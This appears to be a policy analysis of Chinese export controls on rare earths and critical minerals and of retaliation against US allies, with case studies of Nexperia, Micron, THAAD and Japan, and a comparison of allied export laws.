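Suppose a Dutch company orders magnets containing dysprosium, a rare earth that helps magnets work at high temperatures. The Chinese seller must apply for an export licence and submit the contract, a technical description or test report, and documents certifying who will use the magnets and what for. The ministry can require the Dutch government to issue or certify those documents. The buyer must also promise not to change the use or pass the magnets on without permission.

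The ministry has 45 working days to decide on a licence application. That period starts only when it accepts the application, and excludes any time it spends consulting experts or inspecting the buyer. The limit does not apply if the State Council (China's cabinet) has to approve the export or if the buyer is on the watchlist. An ordinary licence covers one export to one buyer. Exporters with good compliance systems and steady customers can apply for a general licence, which covers repeated shipments for up to three years.

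A licence requirement can halt production at a factory even if the ministry approves every application by its deadline. For example, if a factory has four weeks of magnets in stock when China introduces the requirement, and approval takes nine weeks and delivery another three, it will stand idle for eight weeks.

Chinese officials also learn from export licence applications. After reading a few hundred, they know which foreign factories depend most on Chinese magnets and who their customers are. The information requirements and delays don't prove bad faith, since American licences also require information about end users and can take months. But they make deliberate pressure hard to distinguish from slow administration.

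China can also vary the pressure from one buyer to another. In October 2026 a ministry spokesperson said that China was ready to keep easing rare-earth licences for Europe, and hoped Europe would help in return with "key individual cases" of dual-use licences for European technology sought by Chinese entities (Global Times, *China ready to continue facilitating review, approval of rare-earth export licenses*, 2026). *Glädjebesked för EU* (Stenlund, 2026), citing CNBC, reports that the offer stood whether or not China extended its trade truce with the United States. The spokesperson did not name the cases, so it is unclear whether they involved chipmaking equipment.

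Three months earlier, on 24 July, China cut off 14 European organisations from Chinese dual-use items, a day after the EU had sanctioned 14 companies from mainland China and Hong Kong over Russia, according to SMM's *China Puts EU Entities in Export Control Watchlist, Targeting Rare-Earth Supply Chains* (2026). The ban also barred people outside China from passing on Chinese-origin items to the 14 organisations. They included the German arms maker Rheinmetall and InPACT, a French maker of the indium phosphide wafers used in optical chips. SMM says the organisations were put on China's watchlist, but an outright ban is more consistent with its control list.

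### The mineral controls since 2023

In July 2023, three days after the Dutch government published its controls on immersion DUV machines, China announced that exporters would need licences for gallium and germanium, which are used in specialised chips and infrared optics. China makes nearly all of the world's primary gallium and more than half of its germanium. It extended the requirement to graphite in December 2023 and to antimony in 2024.

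On 3 December 2024, the day after the United States restricted HBM, China banned exports of all dual-use items to American military users. It would also generally refuse licences to sell American buyers dual-use goods based on gallium, germanium, antimony or superhard materials, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

Rare earths gave China a stronger means of retaliation. These 17 metals are not especially scarce, but separating them is difficult and polluting, and most countries left the work to China. The International Energy Agency estimated that China accounted for about 91% of refining and 94% of production of sintered magnets, the strongest kind, in 2024. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026), a newsletter and therefore a weaker source, still puts China's share of refining above 90%. Chipmaking equipment needs small amounts of rare earths. Motors with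 rare-earth magnets position wafers in lithography machines, and yttrium coatings protect the inside of etching machines.

In April 2025 China began requiring export licences for seven medium and heavy rare earths, including dysprosium, terbium and yttrium, and for magnets made with some of them. In October it announced licence requirements for five more, and for equipment and technology used to process rare earths, battery materials and superhard materials. The October rules also covered certain foreign-made goods if controlled Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of their value. A covered component worth $10,000 would have needed a Chinese licence if it contained $10 of those materials, compared with $2,500 of controlled content under the usual American threshold of 25%.

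Other parts of the October rules targeted military users and advanced chips. White & Case's *China imposes extraterritorial jurisdiction and a 50% Rule for export controls* describes a presumption of denial for foreign military users. DIGITIMES's *Beijing tightens tech controls, linking rare earths to AI and national security* reports stricter approval for exports linked to advanced semiconductors and AI. The rules singled out logic chips of 14 nanometres or below and memory chips with at least 256 layers, much as American rules set their own thresholds.

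These rules never took full effect. After talks in Malaysia and a summit in South Korea, China suspended them for a year in November 2025, and the United States did the same with its rule on affiliates of listed companies. In November 2026 China extended its suspension to 10 January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The American suspension ends on the same day. China also extended the pause in its near-ban on gallium, germanium and antimony to 27 January, as Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026) reported. The ban on sales to American military users remains, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

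| Chinese announcement | What it restricted | Shortly before | Latest status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July 2023 | Gallium, germanium | Dutch controls on immersion DUV | Licences still required |
| October 2023 | Graphite | Wider US controls on chips | Licences still required |
| August 2024 | Antimony, superhard materials | No equally close trigger | Licences still required |
| December 2024 | Sales of several minerals to the United States; all dual-use sales to its military | US rules on HBM and 140 companies | First part suspended to 27 January 2027; military ban in force |
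| February 2025 | Tungsten, tellurium, bismuth, molybdenum, indium | New US tariffs | In force as of November 2025 |
| April 2025 | Seven rare earths | New US tariffs | In force |
| October 2025 | Five more rare earths, technology, some foreign-made goods | US rule on affiliates | Suspended to 10 January 2027 |

The truce helps allies less than it may seem to. The White House said in November 2025 that China would issue general licences for rare earths and other minerals for the benefit of American end users and their suppliers. The Chinese announcements that Pillsbury examined did not mention general licences. Even if China issued all of them, a Japanese or German factory with no American customers would still need licences under the April rules.

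### Beijing's justification

China's government regards American chip controls as unlawful containment and its own measures as a response. In Article 3 of its Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, China claims a right to take countermeasures when a foreign country breaks international law and "uses various excuses" to suppress it (DLA Piper, 2021). Cui's *Facts and Analysis of the Recent U.S.–China Dispute over Export Controls* notes that China's October 2025 export controls came ten days after Washington extended its own to companies at least half owned by those on its restricted lists. China's commerce ministry also linked the two, but cited the risk of diversion as well, according to Mayer Brown's *PRC Announces New Export Controls on Rare Earth and Battery Materials* (2025).

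The timing supports Beijing's account, since all but one of the measures in the table closely followed an American or Dutch step. But China had probably prepared the October rules earlier and was waiting for an occasion to issue them, because ten days, most of them a national holiday, is very little time to write six detailed announcements.

China's legal argument against American export controls is weaker, because China has adopted methods it calls unlawful, including a 50% ownership rule and claims over foreign-made goods. In its April 2026 regulation, China justifies this partly as reciprocity. Reciprocity may be a fair reason to copy a rival's rules, but it is harder to use as a reason for applying them to a Japanese magnet maker that had no part in the American rules.

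Allied governments need to know whether Beijing is sincere in describing its measures as retaliation. If China mostly responds to particular public measures, the risk of retaliation stays low until an ally announces one, and refusing export licences quietly may keep it low. That could help explain why the Dutch and Japanese governments have preferred discreet steps on servicing chipmaking equipment. If China is building up these powers for its own purposes, an ally gains less by being discreet.

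### The draft controls on AI technologies

On 16 October 2026 China proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to a separate catalogue of technology exports. The draft would prohibit exports of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve defence or critical infrastructure, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). It would restrict exports of design technology for 3D flash memory and for AI chips made from pieces of silicon placed side by side or stacked.

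The draft would still let foreigners use Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces, and it exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Public consultation closed on 15 November.

The ministry says the revision is routine and targets no country. The draft looks weak as a means of retaliation, at least for now, because American companies have the strongest models and the most widely used Chinese ones are open and so largely exempt. It is better suited to keeping Chinese advances in China, and it gives Beijing something more to trade in negotiations. The draft would matter more to allies if Chinese firms took the lead in a technique that Korean memory makers wanted to license.

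### Which partners are most exposed?

A country's exposure to a mineral cut-off depends on its stocks and on other suppliers as well as on how much it buys from China. If China stops all shipments, the country can keep up normal production for

weeks of cover = S ÷ (d − a)

Here S is the stock, measured in weeks of normal use, d is the share of use that China normally supplies, and a is the share that other suppliers can quickly replace. In an invented example, a country with an 8-week stock, d = 0.9 and a = 0.1 can last 10 weeks. A country with a 24-week stock, d = 0.6 and a = 0.2 can last 60 weeks, which is six times as long with only three times the stock.

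The US Geological Survey found that China supplied about 70% of American imports of rare-earth compounds and metals in 2020–2023. The European Commission has estimated that China supplies about 98% of the EU's rare-earth magnets. Japan has reduced China's share of its rare-earth imports from about 90% in 2010 to roughly 60%. These figures come from different years and measure different things, so they allow only a rough comparison.

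| | Dependence on China | Stocks and other supply | Ability to hit back |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | High | A defence stockpile; its own large mine, with refining and magnet production growing | Strong: AI chips, software, aircraft engines, tariffs |
| EU | Very high for magnets | Joint stockpiling only beginning; small plants in France and Estonia | Lithography machines and a large market, but 27 members to consult |
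| Japan | Lower overall, still high for dysprosium and terbium | A national stockpile; a long-term stake in Australian supply | Photoresist and chip equipment |
| South Korea | High for magnets | A national stockpile; little mining or refining | Memory chips, but its firms' factories in China are easy targets |

Japan is the best prepared of the three allies but is still vulnerable. Its imports of dysprosium raw material fell 82% in the first half of 2026, according to a Global Times headline, after Beijing tightened controls on dual-use exports to Japan in January. Beyond minerals, South Korea may have the most to lose, because such a large share of its chip exports has gone to China and Hong Kong. The EU could badly damage Chinese chipmaking through ASML, but only if the Dutch government agreed to accept the consequences, and a joint EU response to coercion requires a qualified majority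 of member states.

### Why China may punish the weaker partner

The two-country example shows why China might put pressure on the weaker member of a coalition even if it is angrier with the stronger one. If A pays B 3 to join, as before, each country's result is 3 − 4p, or 2 when p is 0.25. B could get 1.2 by leaving while A kept its controls, so it leaves once p rises above 0.45. A would stay in until p reached 0.75, because if it gave up, B's controls would end too and A would get nothing.

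China therefore needs a much smaller threat to drive B out. Once B leaves, A gives up as well, because acting alone is not worthwhile. The example favors B by assuming that retaliation would cost both countries the same. A smaller economy with fewer ways to hit back would probably face a higher R too.

China does not always behave this way. In 2025 it confronted the United States directly with rules that affected the whole world, and Washington suspended its affiliates rule. The July 2026 listings targeted European organisations but concerned Russia. By SMM's count, China restricted 21 European entities and 10 American ones between April and July that year, too few to show a preference.

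Rewards can divide a coalition as effectively as threats. China offered Europe easier licences regardless of China's truce with Washington, which made it easier for European governments to stay on good terms with Beijing. A European government that joined new American controls would risk losing those licences, even if China never mentioned the connection.

### The limits on China's leverage

China could easily afford to lose its exports of rare earths and magnets, which are worth only a few billion dollars a year, a tiny share of its trade. But each interruption puts its near-monopoly at risk, because it encourages customers to pay more for supplies from elsewhere. After China restricted shipments in 2010, Japan helped finance Lynas, an Australian company that mines rare earths at home and refines them mostly in Malaysia.

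Rare earth projects started during a supply crisis can fail once it passes. Molycorp, which owned the main American mine, went bankrupt in 2015 after prices collapsed. To prevent a repeat, the Pentagon took a stake in the mine's current owner, MP Materials, in 2025 and guaranteed it a minimum price. The guarantee makes it much harder for Chinese producers to drive the company out of business by selling cheaply. But new mines often take a decade or more to open, and China still does most of the world's separation of dysprosium and terbium, so new supply will reduce China's leverage only slowly.

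China's need for foreign equipment is a more immediate constraint. Its chip factories depend on ASML for lithography machines, spare parts and servicing. If Beijing deprived ASML of magnets, the company would build fewer machines for all its customers, including those in China. Banning ASML from China under the April regulations would harm those Chinese customers even faster. China can hurt Dutch automotive suppliers or arms companies with less harm to itself, but it then has to rely on them to persuade the Dutch government to change its chip policy.

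China's leverage is probably most effective when it causes shortages that are annoying but bearable. A complete cut-off would leave China with nothing more to threaten and give the target a strong reason to build its own refinery. Slow licences and two-month suspensions keep buyers worried without quite forcing them to switch suppliers.

Chinese retaliation should hurt allies less over the next several years as rare-earth refineries and magnet plants open outside China, which gives an ally a reason to wait before joining a control. But the delay its controls would cause China is shrinking too, especially in etching and deposition, so an ally that waits until its magnet supply is secure may join too late to slow China much.

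## What happened when China retaliated against US partners

An ally can look at how China has treated other US partners to estimate how likely China is to punish an export control (p) and how much damage it can do (R). There are few cases, and most concern disputes over a fishing boat, a missile-defence system and Taiwan. These cases are useful for estimating R but a poor guide to p, since Beijing probably cares much more about Taiwan than about etching machines.

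The Nexperia affair of 2025 is harder to classify because the Dutch government had not restricted any exports. It had intervened in a Chinese-owned company that a US export control was about to cover, and China responded by blocking exports from the company's Chinese factories.

### The Dutch intervention in Nexperia

Nexperia, based in Nijmegen, makes transistors, diodes and other simple chips for cars, phones and household electronics. The Chinese electronics company Wingtech bought it between 2018 and 2020 for more than 30 billion yuan, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026). Nexperia makes its wafers mostly in Germany and Britain, then ships them to plants in Asia that cut them into chips, package them and test them. More than 70% of its chips go through China for this work, according to Tan's *The Nexperia Crisis Shows Why Export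 Controls Need Allied Coordination* (2026).

In December 2024, the United States put Wingtech on the Entity List. The restrictions did not cover its subsidiary Nexperia until late September 2025, when Washington announced its affiliates rule. Nexperia's managers had foreseen the danger. In late 2023, they asked the Dutch economic ministry to help Nexperia win recognition as a Dutch company, according to *Dutch government intervened to safeguard continuity of Nexperia* (van Gerven, 2025). Zhang Xuezheng, Wingtech's founder and Nexperia's chief executive, resisted the changes this required.

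On 30 September, one day after it became clear that the American rule would cover Nexperia, economic affairs minister Vincent Karremans invoked the Goods Availability Act, which no minister had used since 1952. His order let him block decisions that could harm Nexperia's production capacity, know-how or continuity, but allowed ordinary production and exports to continue.

Karremans explained his actions to parliament on 19 November in the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs' *Brief van de minister van Economische Zaken* (2025). He accused Zhang of moving equipment, money and intellectual property to a foreign company Zhang controlled, and of planning to close or shrink Nexperia's European sites once he had moved enough. He also rejected reports that the state had taken control of Nexperia.

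The day after the order, several Nexperia directors took Zhang to the Enterprise Chamber, the Amsterdam court that handles disputes inside companies. The court suspended him, appointed a temporary director with a casting vote and put all but one of Wingtech's shares under an administrator. It took these steps at the directors' request, although Tan attributes them to the government. The government joined the case to explain its order.

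### China's export block and the carmakers

On 4 October, while the Dutch order was still secret, China's commerce ministry required licences for everything Nexperia's Chinese plants shipped abroad. Karremans told parliament on 14 October, in another *Brief van de minister van Economische Zaken* (2025), that he had confirmed the order only on 12 October, after others had disclosed it. Quietly refusing export licences may sometimes spare an ally from retaliation, but secrecy helps little when the affected company can complain to Beijing.

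Carmakers soon ran short of chips. They could not simply buy others, because suppliers have to certify each part for uses such as airbags and lighting. A carmaker missing a few dollars' worth of chips may be unable to finish a $30,000 car, while China loses only those few dollars in exports.

Volkswagen and Volvo warned of imminent factory closures, according to Tan. The best-known company affected by the dispute between China and the Netherlands was Honda, a Japanese carmaker that had to stop some of its North American production. The news aggregator AllMind reports that Honda temporarily shut its plant in Mexico, and Honda also cut output in the United States and Canada. It later estimated that the shortage would reduce its operating profit for the year by about 150 billion yen, or roughly $1 billion. Karremans confirmed that production had halted at some companies but did not name them.

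The United States and China settled the matter between them. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in South Korea at the end of October, China agreed to allow exports of Nexperia's chips, and companies could apply for exemptions from the licence rule. The Government of the Netherlands' *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act (Wbg), 6th of November 2025* (2025) shows that the Dutch played only a small part, since Karremans welcomed the deal after China and the United States had "informed" the Netherlands of it.

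He suspended his order on 19 November and called China's steps "a show of goodwill", according to the Government of the Netherlands' *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025). Other restrictions remained in place. Zhang had not returned to his post, the court's administrator still held the shares, and Nexperia still had to tell the ministry about any transfer of equipment or know-how between its sites.

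Wingtech had insisted on Zhang's return as part of any deal, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nexperia’s Chinese Owner Demands Reinstatement of Ousted CEO* (2025), but Zhang did not return.

Tan thinks the allies could have deterred China by threatening joint controls on machine tools, chemicals and aircraft parts if it cut off Nexperia's chips. They would have had to commit to this publicly beforehand. China acted within four days of a secret order, and Washington was then negotiating a truce of its own, so a joint threat in October 2025 would have been hard to organise and not very believable.

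### Where the courts and the company stand

Supplies recovered only partly after the truce, because Nexperia had split. In late October, its headquarters in Nijmegen had stopped sending wafers to its main Chinese plant, in Dongguan, over a payment dispute. The Chinese managers stopped following instructions from headquarters. According to Tan, European carmakers did not find a way around the shortage until January 2026.

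In February the Enterprise Chamber ordered a full investigation and kept Zhang suspended. It found valid reasons to doubt how he had run the company, including careless handling of a conflict of interest, according to the Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia*. Wingtech still owns the shares but cannot vote most of them.

In May, Wingtech sued Nexperia and its managers in a Chinese court in Dongguan, seeking 8 billion yuan and the return of its control over Nexperia. In August, the court froze about 2.14 billion yuan of assets belonging to Nexperia and its equipment unit, along with stakes in several Chinese subsidiaries (Global Times' *Chinese court freezes Nexperia-linked assets* (2026)). Nexperia has responded by suing Wingtech, Zhang and the Chinese subsidiary in the Netherlands for damages it puts at $2 billion (Evertiq's *Nexperia sues Wingtech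 for $2 billion in damages* (2026)).

In the latest important ruling, on 11 November 2026, the Enterprise Chamber ordered Wingtech to withdraw two of its claims in Dongguan and to stop obstructing Nexperia's business, with fines of up to €300 million. It also let the court-appointed officials look for investors, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026). Wingtech says the officials had proposed that it keep the Chinese companies while outsiders take control of the rest. The officials deny seeking a split. Wingtech plans to appeal and argues that the ruling has no legal effect in China.

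As of mid-November, Nexperia was operating as two companies. The Dutch side was adding capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines to replace the Chinese plants. Wingtech, Nexperia's Chinese owner, had lost more than 70% of its stock market value since the start of the year, and its revenue for the first nine months had fallen by 93%. China's export block forced a quick concession from the Dutch government but did not restore Wingtech's control of Nexperia.

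### Did Washington cause the intervention?

The best evidence of American pressure is the minutes of a 12 June 2025 meeting, which the Enterprise Chamber quoted. US officials told the Dutch that "it is almost certain that the CEO will have to be replaced" if Nexperia was to be exempt from the Entity List, ABC 17 News reported. *Dutch and German Regulators Scrutinize Nexperia Transactions Amid US Export Pressures* (2025), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, presents the Dutch order as the next step after Zhang refused to resign. The order came one day after the American rule, which fits that account.

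The Dutch government denies acting under pressure from Washington, according to DutchNews.nl (2026), and it has a reasonable case. The Americans wanted Zhang removed, but the minister's order did not do that. The court removed him, and it had reasons, such as the conflict of interest, that would have mattered without any American rule. Nobody has published evidence that Washington asked for the order.

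The American rule may also have indirectly helped to provoke the conduct that alarmed the Dutch. The court found indications that Zhang changed Nexperia's strategy "under the threat of upcoming sanctions" and stopped keeping to agreements with the ministry. American pressure probably determined when the minister acted and made his decision more consequential, while Zhang's conduct gave him his grounds. Without the rule, the directors might still have gone to court, but the minister would probably not have used a 1952 law that week.

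The Netherlands suffered retaliation without adopting any export control, which is worrying for other allies. In the inequality, an ally faces p only if it joins, but an American rule can expose an ally's companies to Chinese pressure even if the ally stays out. Staying out is therefore less safe than the inequality suggests.

### Warnings over chip equipment

China has threatened the Netherlands and Japan several times over their controls on chipmaking equipment, so its threats can be compared with its actions.

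| Date and country | China's warning | What followed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| March 2023, Netherlands | The Chinese ambassador told a Dutch newspaper that China would not simply swallow the planned controls | Licences for gallium and germanium exports to all countries, three days after the Dutch published their controls |
| April and May 2023, Japan | China's foreign minister urged Tokyo not to help Washington; the commerce ministry reserved the right to act | The same licences; no public measure against Japan alone over chips |
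| 2024, Japan | Officials reportedly threatened severe economic retaliation if Japan further restricted sales and servicing | No public measure against Japan alone that year over chips |
| September 2024, Netherlands | The commerce ministry said it was dissatisfied with the new rules on older immersion DUV machines | No public measure against the Netherlands alone |
| Early 2025, Japan | The commerce ministry spoke of "necessary measures" if Japan adopted further chip controls | Japan adopted them; China took no public measure against Japan alone until the quarrel over Taiwan |

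The 2024 warning was the most specific. In September of that year, Bloomberg reported that Toyota had privately told Japanese officials it feared losing access to minerals needed for cars. Toyota doesn't make chip equipment, but it employs far more people than Tokyo Electron and has much more influence in Japanese politics. A threat to Toyota can therefore affect chip policy even if China never carries it out.

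China's main response to the 2023 controls, a licence requirement for gallium and germanium exports, applied to every importer, so it is impossible to say how much of it was aimed at the Netherlands, Japan or the United States. China also banned Japanese seafood in August 2023, a month after Japan's equipment controls took effect, but the immediate cause was Japan's release of treated water from the Fukushima nuclear plant.

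These threats may have worked without being carried out. Neither ally has a general ban on servicing, although Washington has long wanted one. The allies may fear Chinese retaliation, lost sales, or both. Nexperia received no public warning, so China's public threats are a poor guide to what it will do next.

### Micron and the Korean memory makers

China's 2023 ban on the American memory maker Micron was aimed at the United States, but it also put South Korea in a difficult position. Following the American chip controls of October 2022, China's internet regulator opened a security review of Micron's products in March 2023. In May it barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying them, citing security risks but giving few details.

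Micron estimated that companies based in mainland China and Hong Kong provided about a quarter of its revenue, and that the ban put about half of that at risk, or roughly an eighth of its total revenue.

Samsung and SK Hynix were the obvious replacements for Micron. Before China's regulator had decided whether to ban Micron, the Financial Times reported that the White House had asked South Korea to urge the two firms not to fill the gap if it did. Filling it would have been an unusual case of backfilling, because the buyer's own government would have removed the American supplier. South Korean officials said publicly that the companies would make their own decisions.

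China can raise g, the profit an ally forgoes by not backfilling, whenever it likes by banning an American company whose products the ally also makes. This gives the ally a financial reason to break with the United States. The temptation was strong in 2023, because memory chips were in surplus and the Korean firms were cutting production. It would be weaker in the present shortage.

There is no good public evidence on how much of Micron's business Samsung and SK Hynix took, and Chinese memory makers were competing for it too. The ban proved lasting, and in October 2025 Reuters reported that Micron planned to stop supplying chips for servers in Chinese data centres.

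### Japan and rare earths in 2010

The best-known case of Chinese pressure on Japan began on 7 September 2010, when a Chinese trawler collided with Japanese coast guard ships near the Senkaku Islands and Japan detained the trawler's captain. About two weeks later, traders reported that Chinese shipments of rare earths to Japan had stopped. China denied ordering an embargo.

Prosecutors released the captain on 24 September and cited relations with China among their reasons. Shipments returned to normal only around the end of November.

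World prices of several rare earths rose tenfold or more by the middle of 2011. The halt in shipments to Japan explains only part of this rise, because in July 2010 China had already cut that year's worldwide export quotas by about 40%. Some scholars who later examined Japanese trade figures doubt that there was a general embargo. They found that shipments varied a good deal between ports and products, which may mean that local customs officers acted inconsistently or that reports exaggerated the halt.

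In March 2012 the United States, the European Union and Japan challenged China's quotas and export taxes at the World Trade Organization (WTO). China argued that it was conserving a scarce resource. A WTO panel rejected that argument in March 2014, and the WTO's appeal judges upheld the ruling in August. China abolished the quotas in January 2015 and the taxes that May.

The case was a clear legal victory, but a similar one would be little help to an ally under pressure. It concerned the worldwide quotas, not the stoppage against Japan, and took more than three years from complaint to remedy. China now uses licences that it justifies on security grounds, which are harder to challenge than quotas. The WTO's appeals body has been unable to hear cases since 2019 because the United States blocked the appointment of new judges. Japan gained more from the stocks and Australian supplies it built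 up after 2010.

### South Korea and the missile-defence system

In July 2016 South Korea agreed to host THAAD, an American system for shooting down ballistic missiles, to protect itself from North Korea. China objected that the system's radar could see deep into Chinese territory.

China retaliated against South Korea over the US THAAD missile defense system without ever announcing sanctions. In early 2017, after the Korean conglomerate Lotte gave up a golf course for the system, Chinese inspectors closed most of Lotte's supermarkets in China for alleged breaches of fire rules. Travel agencies stopped selling group tours to South Korea, and Korean pop stars lost concerts and television appearances. Because all this was informal, South Korea had no published measure to challenge.

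After China retaliated, Chinese visitors to South Korea fell from 8.1 million in 2016 to 4.2 million in 2017, and Hyundai's car sales in China dropped sharply. The Hyundai Research Institute estimated in 2017 that the dispute would cost South Korea 8.5 trillion won that year, or about 0.5% of its economic output, and China about 0.01% of its own. The estimate for South Korea may be too high, because the institute belongs to a group with a stake in the dispute and some of Hyundai's customers would have switched to Chinese cars anyway.

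South Korea's exports to China still rose in 2017, largely because Chinese factories kept buying South Korean memory chips. China punished supermarkets and tourism, for which it had other suppliers, but not memory chips, which it needed most. An ally that sells hard-to-replace equipment can likewise expect China to spare that equipment and hurt unrelated businesses instead.

China and South Korea agreed to repair relations in October 2017. South Korea said that it would not add more THAAD batteries, join a US-led missile-defence network or enter a three-way military alliance with the United States and Japan. It maintained that these were existing policies, not promises to China, and it kept the THAAD system it already had. Lotte sold its Chinese supermarkets in 2018, and China did not fully lift its restrictions on group tours until August 2023.

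### Japan and the dispute over Taiwan

Japanese Prime Minister Takaichi's remark in November 2025 about a possible Chinese attack on Taiwan set off China's longest recent campaign against a US partner. China first advised its citizens not to travel to Japan and again halted imports of Japanese seafood. On 6 January 2026 it banned exports of dual-use items to Japan's military and to anyone else who would use them to strengthen that military.

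China did not specify which items the January ban covered, though experts expected it to affect rare earths (Chavez, *Japan decries Chinese export restrictions that could cripple defenses*, 2026). The vague wording left Chinese exporters to guess whether a civilian Japanese buyer might have a military customer. On 29 June, China barred all dual-use exports to 20 named Japanese organisations and put 20 more on a watchlist (China Daily, *China tightens dual-use export controls on Japanese entities*, 2026).

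Japanese trade figures suggest that the effects reached well beyond arms makers. In the first half of 2026, Japan's dysprosium imports fell 82% to 13 tonnes, and China shipped none in January, February, May or June. Yttrium imports fell 74% to 204 tonnes. Nikkei reported these figures from Japan's finance ministry, and Global Times' *Japan's H1 dysprosium raw mineral imports plunge 82%* (2026) repeated them. Japan Today's *China has stalled Japan-bound exports of various critical minerals* describes the stalled shipments as mainly related to defence. But makers of etching machines also need yttrium, so the dispute over Taiwan could eventually hurt Japan's toolmakers.

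The import figures measure missing deliveries, not lost production. Companies can use up their stocks for months before they have to shut down a production line. No comparable figure exists for Japanese output lost to the ban.

Japan has looked for supplies in the United States, Australia and Vietnam. In October 2026 the Financial Times reported that Japan had asked Washington to press China for relief as an yttrium shortage loomed. China's foreign ministry replied that the controls were lawful and aimed to prevent Japan's "remilitarization", according to Global Times' *Export controls on Japan aim to prevent 'remilitarization,' nuclear ambitions* (2026). The January ban was still in force on 13 September, according to the Japanese specialist site Asiatopro's *中国のレアアース輸出規制はいま何が有効か* (2026), and the ministry's October reply gave no sign that China would soon lift it. The US-Chinese truce ended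 the block on Nexperia's chips but has not ended this dispute.

### How likely and how costly is retaliation?

The Netherlands and Japan have tightened their controls on chips and chipmaking equipment at least five times since 2023: the Netherlands in 2023, 2024 and 2025, and Japan in 2023 and 2025. China never publicly answered with a measure against that country alone. This is reassuring, but less than it seems. If the chance of retaliation is p each time, and the five decisions are independent, the chance of escaping all five times is

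(1 − p)⁵

At p = 0.25, the value in the earlier example, the chance of an ally escaping retaliation five times in a row is 24%, so the record fits that value quite well. Even at p = 0.45, the level at which country B abandons the coalition, the chance is about 5%. If the gallium and germanium licences count as retaliation against the Dutch, China retaliated in one of the five cases. Even if p were 0.6, there would be about a 9% chance of one or fewer retaliations in five cases.

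The five decisions were also not really independent, because they involved the same two allies and the same Chinese government, which was dealing with Washington throughout. An ally can therefore learn less from them than from five unrelated decisions.

The sample is also biased, probably in a way that makes retaliation look rarer than it is. Governments adopted the controls they thought China would tolerate and avoided others, such as a general ban on servicing, so nobody knows how China would have responded to those. Slow licences and cancelled orders may also have gone unreported, since a company that depends on Chinese officials has good reason not to complain in public.

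South Korea's experience gives a rough idea of R, the loss if China retaliates. A loss of 0.5% of output would be about €6 billion for the Netherlands. If p, the probability of retaliation, is 0.25, the expected cost is €1.5 billion. This is close to the €1.3 billion of yearly operating profit that ASML would lose if a control stopped half its Chinese sales and other customers made up half of the lost sales. The first figure measures national output rather than company profit, and it depends on a single estimate from a dispute about missiles. But the comparison suggests that Dutch ministers should take retaliation about as seriously as ASML's lost sales.

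Retaliation also hurts different companies than the export controls do. ASML could absorb its lost sales, but retaliation has hurt supermarkets, tour operators and carmakers, which gain nothing from a chip control and so have good reason to lobby against it. It can also hurt companies in other countries, as it did Honda. A Dutch minister who counts only Dutch losses will therefore underestimate R for the coalition.

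China's retaliation has won concessions more often than it has reversed policies. Japan released the captain, South Korea gave assurances and the Netherlands suspended its order. But THAAD stayed in place, Zhang did not return to Nexperia, and neither Japan nor the Netherlands withdrew its equipment controls. An ally that can withstand a few months of retaliation may keep most of its policy, though the current dispute with Japan has already lasted much longer.

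The MATCH Act would require more of the allies than any of these five decisions did. Its countrywide ban on immersion DUV machines and restrictions on servicing them would threaten factories that China has already built, so China's response to narrower controls is weak evidence of how it would respond to the Act.

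## Why export laws differ from one ally to the next

The MATCH Act would give allied governments 150 days to adopt American standards on chipmaking equipment. Whether they could do so depends partly on their own export laws, most of which aim to stop the spread of weapons of mass destruction. CSIS compared these laws in March 2025 and found that every ally it studied could require licences for more chips and machines by listing them, but that none had all the powers the United States has over buyers, uses and services.

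The table updates that comparison. The EU and Dutch entries describe rules in force since November 2025. The other entries date from March 2025 unless they give a later date.

| | Items beyond the international lists | Named buyers | Unlisted items, by use | Services |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | Yes, including AI chips and equipment | Entity List, including Chinese chip firms; extension to affiliates suspended until January 2027 | WMD, military uses, advanced chipmaking in China | WMD, advanced chipmaking in China |
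| EU | The Commission extended the common list in September 2025 | Only through sanctions | WMD, some military uses, cyber-surveillance | WMD, some military uses |
| Netherlands | Yes, in 2023, 2024 and 2025 | Only through sanctions | Same as EU | Same as EU; know-how for listed machines also needs a licence |
| Germany | Yes, 20 items | Only through sanctions | Same as EU | Same as EU |
| Japan | Yes, in 2023, 2024 and 2025 | Buyers linked to WMD or certain military uses | WMD; broader military controls since October 2025 | WMD |
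| South Korea | Legal since August 2024, but not yet used for advanced chips | Buyers under UN sanctions | WMD | WMD; a separate law protects core technologies |
| Taiwan | Yes, including 12 categories of equipment for China | Entity list, including Huawei and SMIC since June 2025 | WMD | None in its trade law; separate rules restrict some engineers |

Taiwan has changed its position most since the CSIS study, which found that no ally had publicly put end-user controls on a Chinese chip or AI company. Three months later Taiwan listed Huawei and SMIC, and its exporters now need permission to sell to either.

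The allies also lack a specific control on supplying China's own toolmakers, as Kevin Wolf, a former US Commerce Department official, told the Senate in February 2023.

### The legal grounds for a control

The EU's Dual-Use Regulation (2021/821) sets a common list, Annex I, of items that need a licence to be exported from the EU, but national authorities decide whether to grant each licence. The European Commission does not process applications or investigate or prosecute companies. CSIS notes that a member state could approve every application it received.

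Article 9 of the regulation lets a member state require licences for items outside Annex I, on grounds of public security or human rights. The Dutch government told MPs that Article 4 of the Strategic Goods Decree already gave its ministers this power. A minister can therefore add a machine to the items that need a licence by issuing an order, without a new law from parliament.

The Netherlands needed further legislation to control know-how. A notice in the Dutch government gazette, the Staatscourant (2024), describes a bill that would let the minister restrict transfers of software and technology on the same grounds. The January 2025 order, *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (Staatscourant, 2025), cites the Strategic Services Act as an additional legal basis for the equipment controls.

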